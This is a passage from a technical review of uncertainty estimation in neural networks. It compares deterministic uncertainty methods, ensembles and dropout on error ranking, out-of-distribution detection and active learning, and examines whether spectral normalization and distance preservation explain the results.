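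The baselines were the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. For dropout and the ensemble, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For example, if two networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.37 nats. If both networks give 0.5, the average is the same but the score is 0, because their predictions are identical, both indicating that the image is ambiguous.

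### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

Besides AUROC, Postels and colleagues used a new measure, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). To compute it, sort all $N$ predictions from least to most uncertain, and let $F_i$ be the accuracy among the first $i$. With a random order, $F_i$ is on average equal to the overall accuracy $F_N$. The area under the lift curve measures how far the actual order improves on this:

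$$\mathrm{AULC} = -1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F_i}{F_N}.$$

The rAULC is an order's AULC divided by the AULC of a perfect order. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0 on average for a random one. The table shows four orders for a network that makes two correct and two wrong predictions.

| Order, least uncertain first | Accuracy among the first 1, 2, 3 and 4 | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|
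| correct, correct, wrong, wrong | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| correct, wrong, correct, wrong | 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| correct, wrong, wrong, correct | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| wrong, correct, correct, wrong | 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |

The last two orders have the same AUROC, but the rAULC is much lower when the most confident prediction is wrong. rAULC is therefore the more relevant measure for a system that acts only on its most confident predictions.

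For each corruption, Postels and colleagues pooled the clean images with those at all five severities. A score can therefore rank errors fairly well just by recognizing corruption. Suppose half the images are clean, and the network classifies 90% of the clean images and 50% of the corrupted ones correctly. A score that assigns one value to every clean image and a higher value to every corrupted one has an AUROC of 0.74 for error ranking, although it cannot distinguish correct from wrong predictions within either group.

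### Errors on corrupted images

| Method | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: rAULC | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
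| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |

Dropout and the ensemble ranked errors best on both datasets, and SNGP was the only DUM that beat softmax entropy on every measure. SNGP achieved about 60% of dropout's improvement in AUROC over softmax on CIFAR-10 and a little under half on CIFAR-100. It needs about a twelfth of dropout's prediction time, so it could be a good tradeoff for a system that has to respond quickly.

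Postels and colleagues also conclude that scores based on feature density rank errors poorly. This is clearly true of DDU, but the results for the other three density methods are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, MIR, DCU and PostNet had slightly higher AUROCs than softmax entropy but slightly lower rAULCs, which suggests that more of their errors were among their most confident predictions. On CIFAR-100, all three had lower AUROCs than softmax entropy, but PostNet had a slightly higher rAULC.

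A more accurate classifier does not necessarily rank its errors better. DCU was by far the most accurate method on clean CIFAR-10 images, but its AUROC for error ranking was only 0.012 higher than that of softmax entropy.

### Separating the score from the features

SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalization, and Postels and colleagues set the same limit of 7 for both on CIFAR-10. But SNGP had an AUROC of 0.833 and DDU had 0.673, so the constraint on the features cannot explain the gap. The methods differ mainly in that SNGP computes uncertainty from the output of a Gaussian process, while DDU uses the density of the features.

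The features probably matter too. DDU and MIR both fit a Gaussian mixture to the features, but MIR regularizes them with a reconstruction task instead of spectral normalization, and MIR's AUROC was 0.790. However, comparing DDU with either SNGP or MIR doesn't isolate a single cause. Postels and colleagues trained SNGP with a different optimizer and a lower dropout rate than DDU. MIR and DDU also differ in their scores, because MIR uses the density under the whole mixture, while Postels and colleagues' version of DDU uses the density under one component.

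A cleaner experiment would compute several scores from the same trained network. DDU's network has a softmax layer, and its accuracy of 88.4% was about the same as the softmax baseline's, so its softmax entropy would probably have ranked errors about as well as the baseline's. DDU uses that entropy to judge familiar inputs, so testing the density alone covers only half of the method.

The comparison is also a weak test of distance awareness. Spectral normalization with a limit of 7 does not guarantee a lower bound on feature distances. For DUQ, Postels and colleagues searched over strengths of the gradient penalty and chose zero, so they trained it with no constraint on distances. They selected the strength by validation loss, which favours weak constraints, whereas van Amersfoort and colleagues selected it by error ranking.

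The results are consistent with this difference. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the DUQ that Postels and colleagues trained detected SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.843. In the 2020 experiments, DUQ reached 0.861 without the penalty and 0.927 with it. The 2022 figures for DUQ therefore measure how well its centroid layer works without the penalty.

### Segmentation of street scenes

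Postels and colleagues then applied the methods to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "building" to every pixel. DUQ did not converge. They left out PostNet because its training was unstable, and DCU because contrastive learning needs minibatches too large to be practical for segmentation. They extended SNGP by applying the same Gaussian process to the features at every location.

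For MIR, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to features from individual locations, after using principal component analysis to compress each location's 1,024 features to 32. This compression keeps the directions in which the training data vary most, so it may discard others that would reveal an unfamiliar input.

Postels and colleagues used two datasets. Cityscapes-C consists of real street photographs with the same 15 corruptions, and CARLA-C comes from a driving simulator. For CARLA-C, they trained the networks on midday scenes from four simulated towns, then lowered the sun in steps until it was 5 degrees below the horizon. They also increased the rain in four steps. The camera followed the same route under every condition, so changes in the images came from the light and weather, not from different streets.

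| Method | Cityscapes-C: AUROC | Cityscapes-C: rAULC | CARLA-C: AUROC | CARLA-C: rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperforms softmax entropy on both datasets. Their results support this on Cityscapes-C, where SNGP was about as good as the ensemble, but not on CARLA-C. There, SNGP was slightly worse than softmax on both measures, though the gaps are so small that the two methods are effectively tied.

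The results for dropout and ensembles, which need more computation, also depend on the dataset. Both had a clear advantage on artificial corruptions, but it did not carry over to the changes in light and weather in CARLA-C. On that dataset, dropout had worse AUROC and rAULC than plain softmax. The ensemble had the best AUROC, but softmax had the best rAULC.

Postels and colleagues also show examples in which softmax does badly. When the sun was below the horizon, every network they show labelled most of the sky as "building", and the softmax network was the most confident in this error. Dropout, SNGP and MIR gave the wrongly labelled area higher uncertainty. These examples come from the most extreme condition, whereas the table pools all conditions, so softmax may rank errors well overall and still fail badly at night.

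DDU's AUROC of 0.467 on CARLA-C is below chance, so its uncertainty was on average slightly lower on wrong pixels than on correct ones. Feature collapse could cause this. If the features of a dark sky are close to those of buildings, the classifier predicts "building" and the density under that class is high. The experiment did not test this explanation, and feature collapse would not fully explain the difference from SNGP, because SNGP uses the same kind of constraint.

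### Detecting images from other datasets

The OOD detection results come from the same study, but this comparison leaves out softmax entropy and PostNet. The columns show AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested on images from another dataset. STL-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Method | CIFAR-10: STL-10 | CIFAR-10: SVHN | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100: STL-10 | CIFAR-100: SVHN | CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10 |
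|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.686 | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.772 | 0.846 | 0.735 |
| Ensemble | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.801 | 0.741 | 0.756 |
| DUQ | 0.633 | 0.843 | 0.766 | – | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.726 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.744 | 0.795 | 0.686 |
| DDU | 0.737 | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.698 | 0.809 | 0.764 |
| MIR | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.809 | 0.663 |
| DCU | 0.725 | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.798 | 0.978 | 0.755 |

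Postels and colleagues report that DUMs can outperform dropout and ensembles at this task. A DUM had the highest AUROC in four of the six tests, but in three of those it was DCU, which was trained longer and with heavier augmentation. Without DCU, a DUM leads in only two tests. In one of them, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, DDU beat the ensemble by 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.019 between runs.

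Neither family of regularization is better in every test. Excluding DCU, MIR had a higher AUROC than SNGP in three tests and a lower one in the other three. SNGP beat both dropout and the ensemble only on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

The choice of unfamiliar dataset matters as much as the choice of method. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ensemble was the best detector of STL-10 images but the second worst of CIFAR-100 images. STL-10 is also an odd test for these networks because it shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. A detector therefore scores higher for flagging a photograph of a cat that the classifier may well label correctly.

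DCU's results show most clearly that the two tests measure different abilities. On CIFAR-10, it detected house numbers almost perfectly but ranked its errors barely better than softmax. DDU does not fit this pattern because it was also the worst method on CIFAR-10 at detecting both house numbers and CIFAR-100 images.

### Why DDU looks better elsewhere

Mukhoti and colleagues obtained much better results with DDU, both in separating clothing from digits and in active learning. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, an independent comparison from 2022, also gives DDU a higher AUROC on CIFAR-100 against SVHN than the benchmark does (0.896 compared with 0.809).

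Some of the difference comes from the tasks. Clothing differs from digits far more than a blurred photograph differs from a sharp one. A score should also ignore ambiguous images in active learning, whereas in error ranking it should flag them because the network often gets them wrong. A score that responds only to unfamiliarity will therefore do better in active learning than in error ranking.

The implementations also differ. Postels and colleagues used public code for DUQ and SNGP but wrote their own version of DDU. They gave every method the same basic network, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues changed the shortcut connections and activation function for DDU. The two groups' density scores also differ but usually rank inputs similarly, so this difference probably matters less.

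The networks in the benchmark were also relatively weak. Their softmax baseline reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 96% in the SNGP experiments by Liu and colleagues. One likely reason is weaker data augmentation. Postels and colleagues flipped the images and varied their brightness and contrast, but do not mention the random crops that are standard for CIFAR-10. Their main text and appendix also describe different networks, a ResNet-50 in one and a ResNet-18 with 100 features in the other.

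Given how large these differences are, the benchmark's low scores for DDU show that its performance depends heavily on its implementation and the task, but they do not refute the earlier results.

### A larger benchmark from 2026

The *probly* benchmark compares DUMs with a much wider range of methods on three tasks. Its results for selective prediction and OOD detection come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and are averaged over three runs.

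In selective prediction, a system declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs and is scored by its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. A single ordinary network was hard to beat, and PostNet did consistently worse. But unlike rAULC, this score does not correct for overall accuracy. If inputs were rejected at random, a classifier with 80% accuracy would score 0.80 on average, compared with 0.76 for one with 76% accuracy. PostNet's poor result could therefore come partly from less accurate predictions, a problem it also had on CIFAR-100 in the 2022 benchmark.

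An ordinary network was much less competitive at detecting images very different from ImageNet, namely close-up textures and photographs of plants. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed it, as did CreRL, which predicts a set of possible class distributions. PostNet was again among the weakest methods. Lower accuracy does not directly explain this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

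The third task was active learning. On CIFAR-10, the training set began with 1,000 labelled images and grew over nine rounds. Ensembles did best, but DUQ and VBLL each came close with a single network. VBLL gives an ordinary network a Bayesian output layer. DUQ did better here, where it used a gradient penalty, than in the 2022 benchmark.

It is less clear that DUQ's good results came from its uncertainty score. The ensembles' lead came mostly from better predictions, since ensembles trained on randomly chosen images already matched an ordinary network trained on images selected by uncertainty. DUQ may also have benefited from better predictions. The best selection method was margin sampling, which picks the images with the smallest gap in probability between the two most probable classes. This gap measures total uncertainty, and scores for total uncertainty did at least as well as purely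 epistemic ones.

In active learning on two small tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most did not even beat random selection. Epistemic uncertainty should in theory be most useful in active learning, so these results are a reason not to choose a method based on one dataset.

### What an OOD test measures

Some researchers doubt that OOD detection tests epistemic uncertainty at all. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the regret, which is the network's expected loss on an input minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. Suppose the correct label of an image is "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3. Predicting "dog" is wrong 70% of the time and predicting "cat" is wrong 30% of the time, so a network that predicts "dog" has a regret of 0.4. If both labels have probability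 0.5, either prediction has a regret of 0, because more knowledge would not help.

Several common scores estimate the regret. For example, the entropy difference that Postels and colleagues used for dropout and ensembles equals the expected regret under the log loss for a Bayesian model.

The best score for OOD detection is a different quantity. If $p_{\text{id}}$ and $p_{\text{ood}}$ are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that the ratio

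$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

detects the most unfamiliar inputs at any given false alarm rate. This ratio does not depend on the labels, the classifier or its loss.

The ideal detector depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. Suppose familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is $e^{3x-4.5}$, which is 0.011 at $x=0$ and about $3\times10^{-9}$ at $x=-5$. The ideal detector for this test therefore ranks $x=-5$ as less likely to be unfamiliar than $x=0$, although $x=-5$ lies five standard deviations from the training mean. If the unfamiliar inputs instead have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the ratio is highest at $x=0$, so the ideal detector flags the most typical input first.

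An example from Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A classifier confidently labels an airplane a cat, and even a good measure of uncertainty about cats and dogs may not flag the airplane.

Error ranking is not a pure test of epistemic uncertainty either. If $A$ is the unavoidable part of the expected error and $E$ is the regret, the best score for ranking errors is the sum $A+E$. Paplhám and colleagues prove a more general result for a system that must keep both its error and its regret below set limits while answering as many inputs as possible. The system should reject inputs with high values of

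$$(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E,$$

where $\lambda$ lies between one half and 1 and depends on the limits. At one half, this orders inputs by their total error, and at 1 by regret alone.

The two orders can conflict. Suppose one image has an unavoidable error of 0.5 and no regret, while another has no unavoidable error and a regret of 0.3. A perfect epistemic score would rank the second image as more uncertain, but the network is more likely to be wrong about the first. DDU's poor error ranking is therefore a good reason not to use its density alone to decide which predictions to trust, but weaker evidence that the density fails to measure epistemic uncertainty.

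Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled and found that the methods' ranking by regret differed greatly from their rankings by OOD detection and active learning. They conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty score is meant to support.

Some systems must decide whether an input is unfamiliar. An image of a house number has no correct label among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so even the best prediction is wrong. Regret, if extended to this case, would therefore be zero, yet the system should hand the image to a person. This makes regret a poor guide to inputs from outside the known classes. OOD detection directly tests whether the system can recognize them, but the test is informative only if its unfamiliar images resemble those the system will receive in use.

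## Testing whether the constraint causes the improvement

The methods in these benchmarks differ in their features, output layers and training, so SNGP's good results do not show that preserving distances helped. Experiments could test this by varying only the strength of the constraint, or by measuring how well networks preserve distances and checking whether better preservation goes with better uncertainty estimates.

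### Varying the strength of the constraint

Postels and colleagues trained four methods on handwritten digits at many regularization strengths. They rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees in steps of 20 and computed the rAULC, their measure of error ranking, over all rotations. The table shows the Spearman and Pearson correlations between regularization strength and rAULC. Spearman depends only on rank order, while Pearson measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

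| Method | Setting varied | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIR | weight of the reconstruction loss | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| SNGP | limit on the spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DDU | limit on the spectral norm | −0.43 | −0.30 |
| DUQ | weight of the gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |

For MIR, a larger weight almost always meant better error ranking. For DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty generally made it worse.

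The signs of the correlations for SNGP and DDU are ambiguous, because a smaller limit means a stronger constraint. Postels and colleagues describe the numbers as correlations with regularization strength, but do not say whether they reversed the signs for these two methods. If they did, a tighter constraint was associated with better results for SNGP and worse results for DDU. If they did not, the associations were the other way around. They searched only eleven limits, from 1 to 15, so a correlation of −0.43 could easily arise by chance, and 0.61 would be borderline.

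The networks were also unsuitable for testing distance preservation. They had three fully connected hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each, without the residual connections that spectral normalization needs to give a lower bound on distances. The results for SNGP and DDU therefore concern only smoothness. DUQ's result is more relevant to distance preservation, since the gradient penalty at least discourages a network from being insensitive to its input.

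Rotation is also an awkward test of error ranking, because a 6 turned upside down looks like an ordinary 9. The network will get it wrong, but a measure of unfamiliarity should not be expected to flag it. Postels and colleagues also measured OOD detection, using clothing and characters from many alphabets as the unfamiliar images. Again, they found a relationship between regularization strength and performance for MIR but not for the distance-aware methods. They suspect that Euclidean distance is not meaningful for images.

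MIR's correlation is good evidence that the reconstruction task improved its scores in this experiment. It is weaker evidence that the improvement came from retained information, because an additional loss can also regularize a network in other ways. Telling these explanations apart would require a control that regularizes the network without a reconstruction task.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) examined other design choices in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. They found that training the feature network separately from the uncertainty layer could significantly improve the results. The prior, which is the distribution assumed before any data is observed, had little effect. An expressive network was crucial, and constraints intended to prevent feature collapse could worsen the trade-off between detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting correctly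 on shifted ones. A constraint can therefore worsen results by making the network less expressive, even if it preserves useful differences between inputs.

### Regression tasks with known uncertainty

OOD detection and error ranking are indirect tests, because nobody knows the correct epistemic uncertainty for a photograph. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built regression tasks where the correct value is known. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets but generated new target values, using functions drawn from a known distribution and noise of known size. They could then calculate how probable each function was given the training examples.

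Let $F$ be a random function drawn from this posterior distribution, and let $\hat y(x)$ be the network's prediction. With squared error as the loss, the epistemic uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{EU}(x)=\mathrm{Var}[F(x)]+\big(\mathbb E[F(x)]-\hat y(x)\big)^2.$$

The first term measures how much the plausible functions disagree, and the second is the squared distance between the network's prediction and their mean. If the plausible values at $x$ have a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 for a network that predicts 3 and 4.5 for a network that predicts 5, even though both learned from the same data.

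Wizgall and colleagues drew the functions from Gaussian processes, tree models and small Bayesian neural networks. They combined these functions with four noise patterns and two ways of covering the input space to create 312 tasks, and repeated each task with ten random seeds. They tested 17 methods by computing the Spearman correlation between estimated and true uncertainty.

The average correlations for epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The two best methods were VLGP, a variational Gaussian process, and a version of SNGP that also models input-dependent noise. Every method tracked the variance of the plausible functions, which reflects missing data, better than it tracked the full epistemic uncertainty, which also includes the method's avoidable errors.

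SNGP also separated the two kinds of uncertainty fairly well. The true variance of the plausible functions had an average correlation of 0.42 with the true noise level, so good estimates of the two should also be correlated. SNGP's estimates had a correlation of 0.46, which is 0.04 above the true correlation. But when the comparison used the full epistemic uncertainty, this excess rose to 0.17.

The comparison most relevant to feature collapse is with deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on the features of an unconstrained network. SNGP's uncertainty estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the true epistemic uncertainty, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning. This gap cannot be attributed entirely to spectral normalization, because the two methods also build and approximate their Gaussian processes differently.

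The benchmark may also favour distance-aware methods. If a Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel generates the true function, uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The methods did somewhat better when the true function came from a prior like their own, but the best and worst methods were the same for all three priors. SNGP therefore also succeeds on functions that don't come from a Gaussian process. However, this result is from tabular data, where distances between inputs are probably more meaningful than distances between images.

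### Spectral normalization against weight decay

To isolate the constraint's effect, Wizgall and colleagues trained eight neural-network methods in three versions: without spectral normalization, with it, and with strong weight decay instead. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it regularizes the network without specifically preserving distances. They tuned each version separately and compared them on 195 tasks per method.

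They also measured distance preservation directly. For each trained network, they drew 20,000 random pairs of inputs, kept the closest quarter, and computed the Spearman correlation between these pairs' distances in input space and in feature space. Spectral normalization raised this correlation by 0.21 on average, and weight decay by only 0.01.

Four of the methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features. Two of these use Laplace approximations, and one of the two, FSP-Laplace, places a prior over functions. DEUP trains a second model to predict the first one's error, and evidential regression outputs the parameters of a distribution over predictions. The other four compare several networks or several versions of one network. For example, SWAG samples from a Gaussian fitted to the weights reached during training, and bagging trains an ensemble on resampled data.

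The table gives changes relative to the unconstrained version. The last two columns give the remaining prediction error, where 0.50 means the error halved.

| Method | Uncertainty correlation: spectral normalization | Uncertainty correlation: weight decay | Distance preservation: spectral normalization | Error ratio: spectral normalization | Error ratio: weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | +0.103 | +0.049 | +0.172 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
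| FSP-Laplace | +0.108 | +0.046 | +0.155 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| DEUP | +0.108 | +0.020 | +0.345 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Evidential regression | +0.109 | +0.023 | +0.184 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| SWAG | −0.080 | −0.016 | +0.237 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Dropout | −0.006 | −0.020 | +0.244 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Ensemble | +0.002 | −0.001 | +0.179 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Bagging | −0.026 | −0.035 | +0.150 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

All eight methods preserved distances better, but only the four that depend on a single network's features gave better uncertainty estimates. The feature-collapse account predicts this difference. Separately trained networks can disagree about an unfamiliar input even if each of them maps it onto familiar features, because they may map it to different places.

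Weight decay produced at most about half of the improvement, so regularization in general does not explain all of it. But weight decay is an imperfect control, because spectral normalization also made the predictions much more accurate. Spectral normalization cut the error of the first four methods by more than half, while weight decay cut it by 9% to 36%. The better uncertainty estimates could therefore be a by-product of a better fit.

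Wizgall and colleagues therefore used a regression to relate the improvement to changes in distance preservation, prediction error and network depth. For this analysis, they measured how well the scores tracked the variance of the plausible functions, which does not depend on the network's own predictions. For the two Laplace methods, distance preservation explained the advantage of spectral normalization, since whether a network used spectral normalization added nothing once the regression included distance preservation. Prediction error also contributed, but its standardized coefficients were smaller, at 0.30 and 0.26 in absolute value, compared with 0.40 and 0.51 for distance preservation.

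For the two Laplace methods, there was again a relationship among the spectrally normalized networks: those whose distance preservation rose more also improved more. DEUP and evidential regression showed no such relationship, although DEUP had the largest increase in distance preservation of all eight methods. Something else must have caused at least part of their improvement, plausibly greater accuracy. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that preserving distances helps the two Laplace methods, but not that it explains every gain from spectral normalization. Even for those two, the researchers controlled only whether a network used the constraint, not how well it preserved distances.

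As a rough estimate, spectral normalization would account for less than half of the 0.27 gap between SNGP and deep kernel learning if deep kernel learning gained as much from it as the first four methods did. Deep kernel learning might gain more, since the usual training objective for a Gaussian process rewards merging features.

Deeper networks preserved distances less well in all eight methods. For DEUP and the two Laplace methods, spectral normalization also helped more in deeper networks. The networks had at most four residual blocks, so the effect might be larger in the much deeper networks used for images. This extrapolation is especially uncertain because an automatic search chose the depths. Image networks also have to discard most of their input dimensions, which a network with a dozen input variables doesn't have to do.

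### Red wine, white wine and distance

Wizgall and colleagues then tested whether these methods detect anything besides distance. They trained on white wines described by eleven chemical measurements and used epistemic uncertainty to separate red wines from new white ones. Red wines lie far from white wines on average, so the task is easy. Mahalanobis distance alone gave an AUROC of 0.982.

A harder version of the task used red and white wines selected to have the same distribution of Mahalanobis distances from the training data. This left an average of 134 wines of each colour. The selected red wines differed from the white ones mainly in their combination of measurements, such as less sulphur dioxide together with higher acidity and pH.

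| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Laplace with spectral normalization | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |

Once the distances matched, SNGP separated the wines little better than chance, while a classifier still separated them with an AUROC of 0.954. The measurements therefore contained plenty of information that SNGP's uncertainty did not reflect. But the classifier had learned from labelled red wines, so a good uncertainty score need not match its AUROC. In the tasks where a Gaussian process generated the targets, even the true variance of the plausible functions separated the matched wines with an AUROC of only 0.643.

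SNGP also failed to meet that weaker standard. In the same tasks, the true variance was 36% higher for the matched red wines than for the white ones. The ensemble's estimate was 49% higher for the reds, while SNGP's was 15% lower. An exact Gaussian process gave an estimate 27% higher, so a method based on distances between inputs can detect the difference. SNGP may have lost it in its learned features or in its approximate output layer.

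Yet SNGP estimated uncertainty among the white wines better than the ensemble did. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the true variance after accounting for distance, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble. Good estimates near the training data therefore did not carry over to this kind of unfamiliar input. The test covers only one shift and few wines, but it shows that a method can have a high AUROC on distant inputs and still fail on closer ones.

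Spectral normalization improved the Laplace method in both versions of the test, raising its AUROC from 0.933 to 0.982 on all wines and from 0.424 to 0.580 on the matched ones. So the constraint recovered some, but far from all, of the useful differences.

### Spectral normalization on images

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2026) added spectral normalization and then a residual connection to a small convolutional network, keeping the rest of the architecture fixed. They trained the network on five CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five, along with the house numbers of SVHN, as unfamiliar images. All results are averages over ten seeds.

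After training, they froze the network and computed uncertainty from its features in several ways. One was a last-layer ensemble, a set of linear classifiers that share features and whose disagreement measures uncertainty. With a penalty that made the classifiers' weights differ, the ensemble's AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.676 to 0.737 when the network had both spectral normalization and the residual connection. With a penalty that made their internal activations differ instead, it rose from 0.544 to 0.628. This is compatible with the lack of improvement for ensembles in the regression study, because those ensembles consisted of separate networks, whereas these classifiers all depend on one network's features.

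Orthonormal certificates, the linear functions trained to output zero on familiar data, did not benefit in the same way. Their AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.305 to 0.202, further below chance. For the held-out classes it rose from 0.456 to 0.505, which is about chance.

A simple change to the score helped the certificates more. Their usual score is the length of the output vector, which can be large just because the feature vector is long. Gillis and colleagues divided this score by the length of the feature vector, so that only the feature vector's direction counted. For unfamiliar images similar to the training data, this raised the AUROC by 0.16 to 0.18 on four different networks. The features did not change, so feature collapse could not have caused the part of the failure that the new score fixed. On one of the networks, however, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.794 to 0.300,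 because there the length of the feature vector had distinguished the unfamiliar images.

A better network also made a larger difference than spectral normalization. Replacing the small network, which had an accuracy of 82.1%, with a wide residual network at 93.5% raised the certificates' AUROC for house numbers from 0.223 to 0.792. The AUROC of the ensemble with differing weights rose from 0.685 to 0.869. Gillis and colleagues conclude that the quality of the features matters for the certificates and that smoothness does not. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the better network also has residual connections, which are one of the two parts of the usual method for preserving distances.

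They also compared an ordinary wide residual network with three trained to resist adversarial attacks. Such training makes a network smoother, yet the ensemble's AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.922 to between 0.836 and 0.875. Accuracy also fell by five to eight points, so worse features may explain the drop in AUROC, but either way, smoothness alone does not prevent feature collapse.

### When tighter clusters improve detection

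Neural collapse, the shrinking of each class's features towards a single point, resembles a severe form of feature collapse. Some studies have linked it to worse OOD detection, and others to better.

In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) rescaled the feature vectors of residual networks to a fixed length. Neural collapse then appeared earlier in training, and the networks detected out-of-distribution (OOD) images better on the tests used for DDU. The rescaling may also have helped in other ways, and Haas, Yolland and Rabus do not claim that neural collapse is the only explanation. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found that when a layer had stronger neural collapse, its features were better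 for OOD detection but generalized less well to new data.

Tighter clusters can make unfamiliar inputs much easier to detect. Suppose two classes have features centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unfamiliar input has the feature 0. The input is two standard deviations from either centre. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1 and leaves the unfamiliar feature at 0, the input is ten standard deviations away.

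The benefit disappears if the network maps the unfamiliar input to the same place as familiar ones. In the toy problem where only $x_1$ predicts the label, a fully collapsed network might map every input to the sign of $x_1$. The point $(1,1000)$ would then land on a class centre, and no score could detect it. Neural collapse describes where the network maps training inputs, and feature collapse depends on where it maps unfamiliar ones, so the two can occur together but one does not imply the other.

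These findings don't contradict the basic argument about feature collapse, since no score can separate inputs with identical features. But like the results from the networks trained on rock photographs, they undermine the assumption that more variation within each class must make detection easier. To find out whether feature collapse limits a detector, researchers have to examine the features of unfamiliar inputs directly, as Li and colleagues did with their oracle classifier, and not only the spread of the training features.

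## Methods that combine the two properties

Invertible residual networks have both distance awareness and informative features by construction. Several later designs are intended to provide similar benefits with less computation, but they replace the guarantees with extra training terms or a different choice of layer.

### Invertible residual networks

*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) builds networks from residual blocks $F(x)=x+g(x)$ in which every branch $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1. By the same argument as for spectral normalization, each block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. The condition also makes each block invertible, so the features determine the input exactly.

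The inverse has no formula, but a simple iteration computes it. To recover $x$ from $y=x+g(x)$, start with $x_0=y$ and repeat

$$x_{i+1}=y-g(x_i).$$

Since $x=y-g(x)$, the error after each step is $g(x)-g(x_i)$, which is at most $c$ times the previous error. For example, if $g(x)=x/2$ and $y=3$, the iteration gives 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, and approaches the correct value of 2. With $c=0.5$, four steps always reduce the error at least tenfold, but with $c=0.9$, this can take 22 steps. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) uses the same iteration to invert self-attention, the layer that combines information from different positions in a transformer.

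The iteration that computes the inverse is a useful test of how much information about the input is preserved in a network's output, although an uncertainty score does not need the inverse. Behrmann and colleagues used it to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images with no visible error after 5 to 20 steps. It failed on a network with the same architecture but no constraint. However, an unconstrained network trained on handwritten digits was invertible, so the constraint, though sufficient for invertibility, is not necessary.

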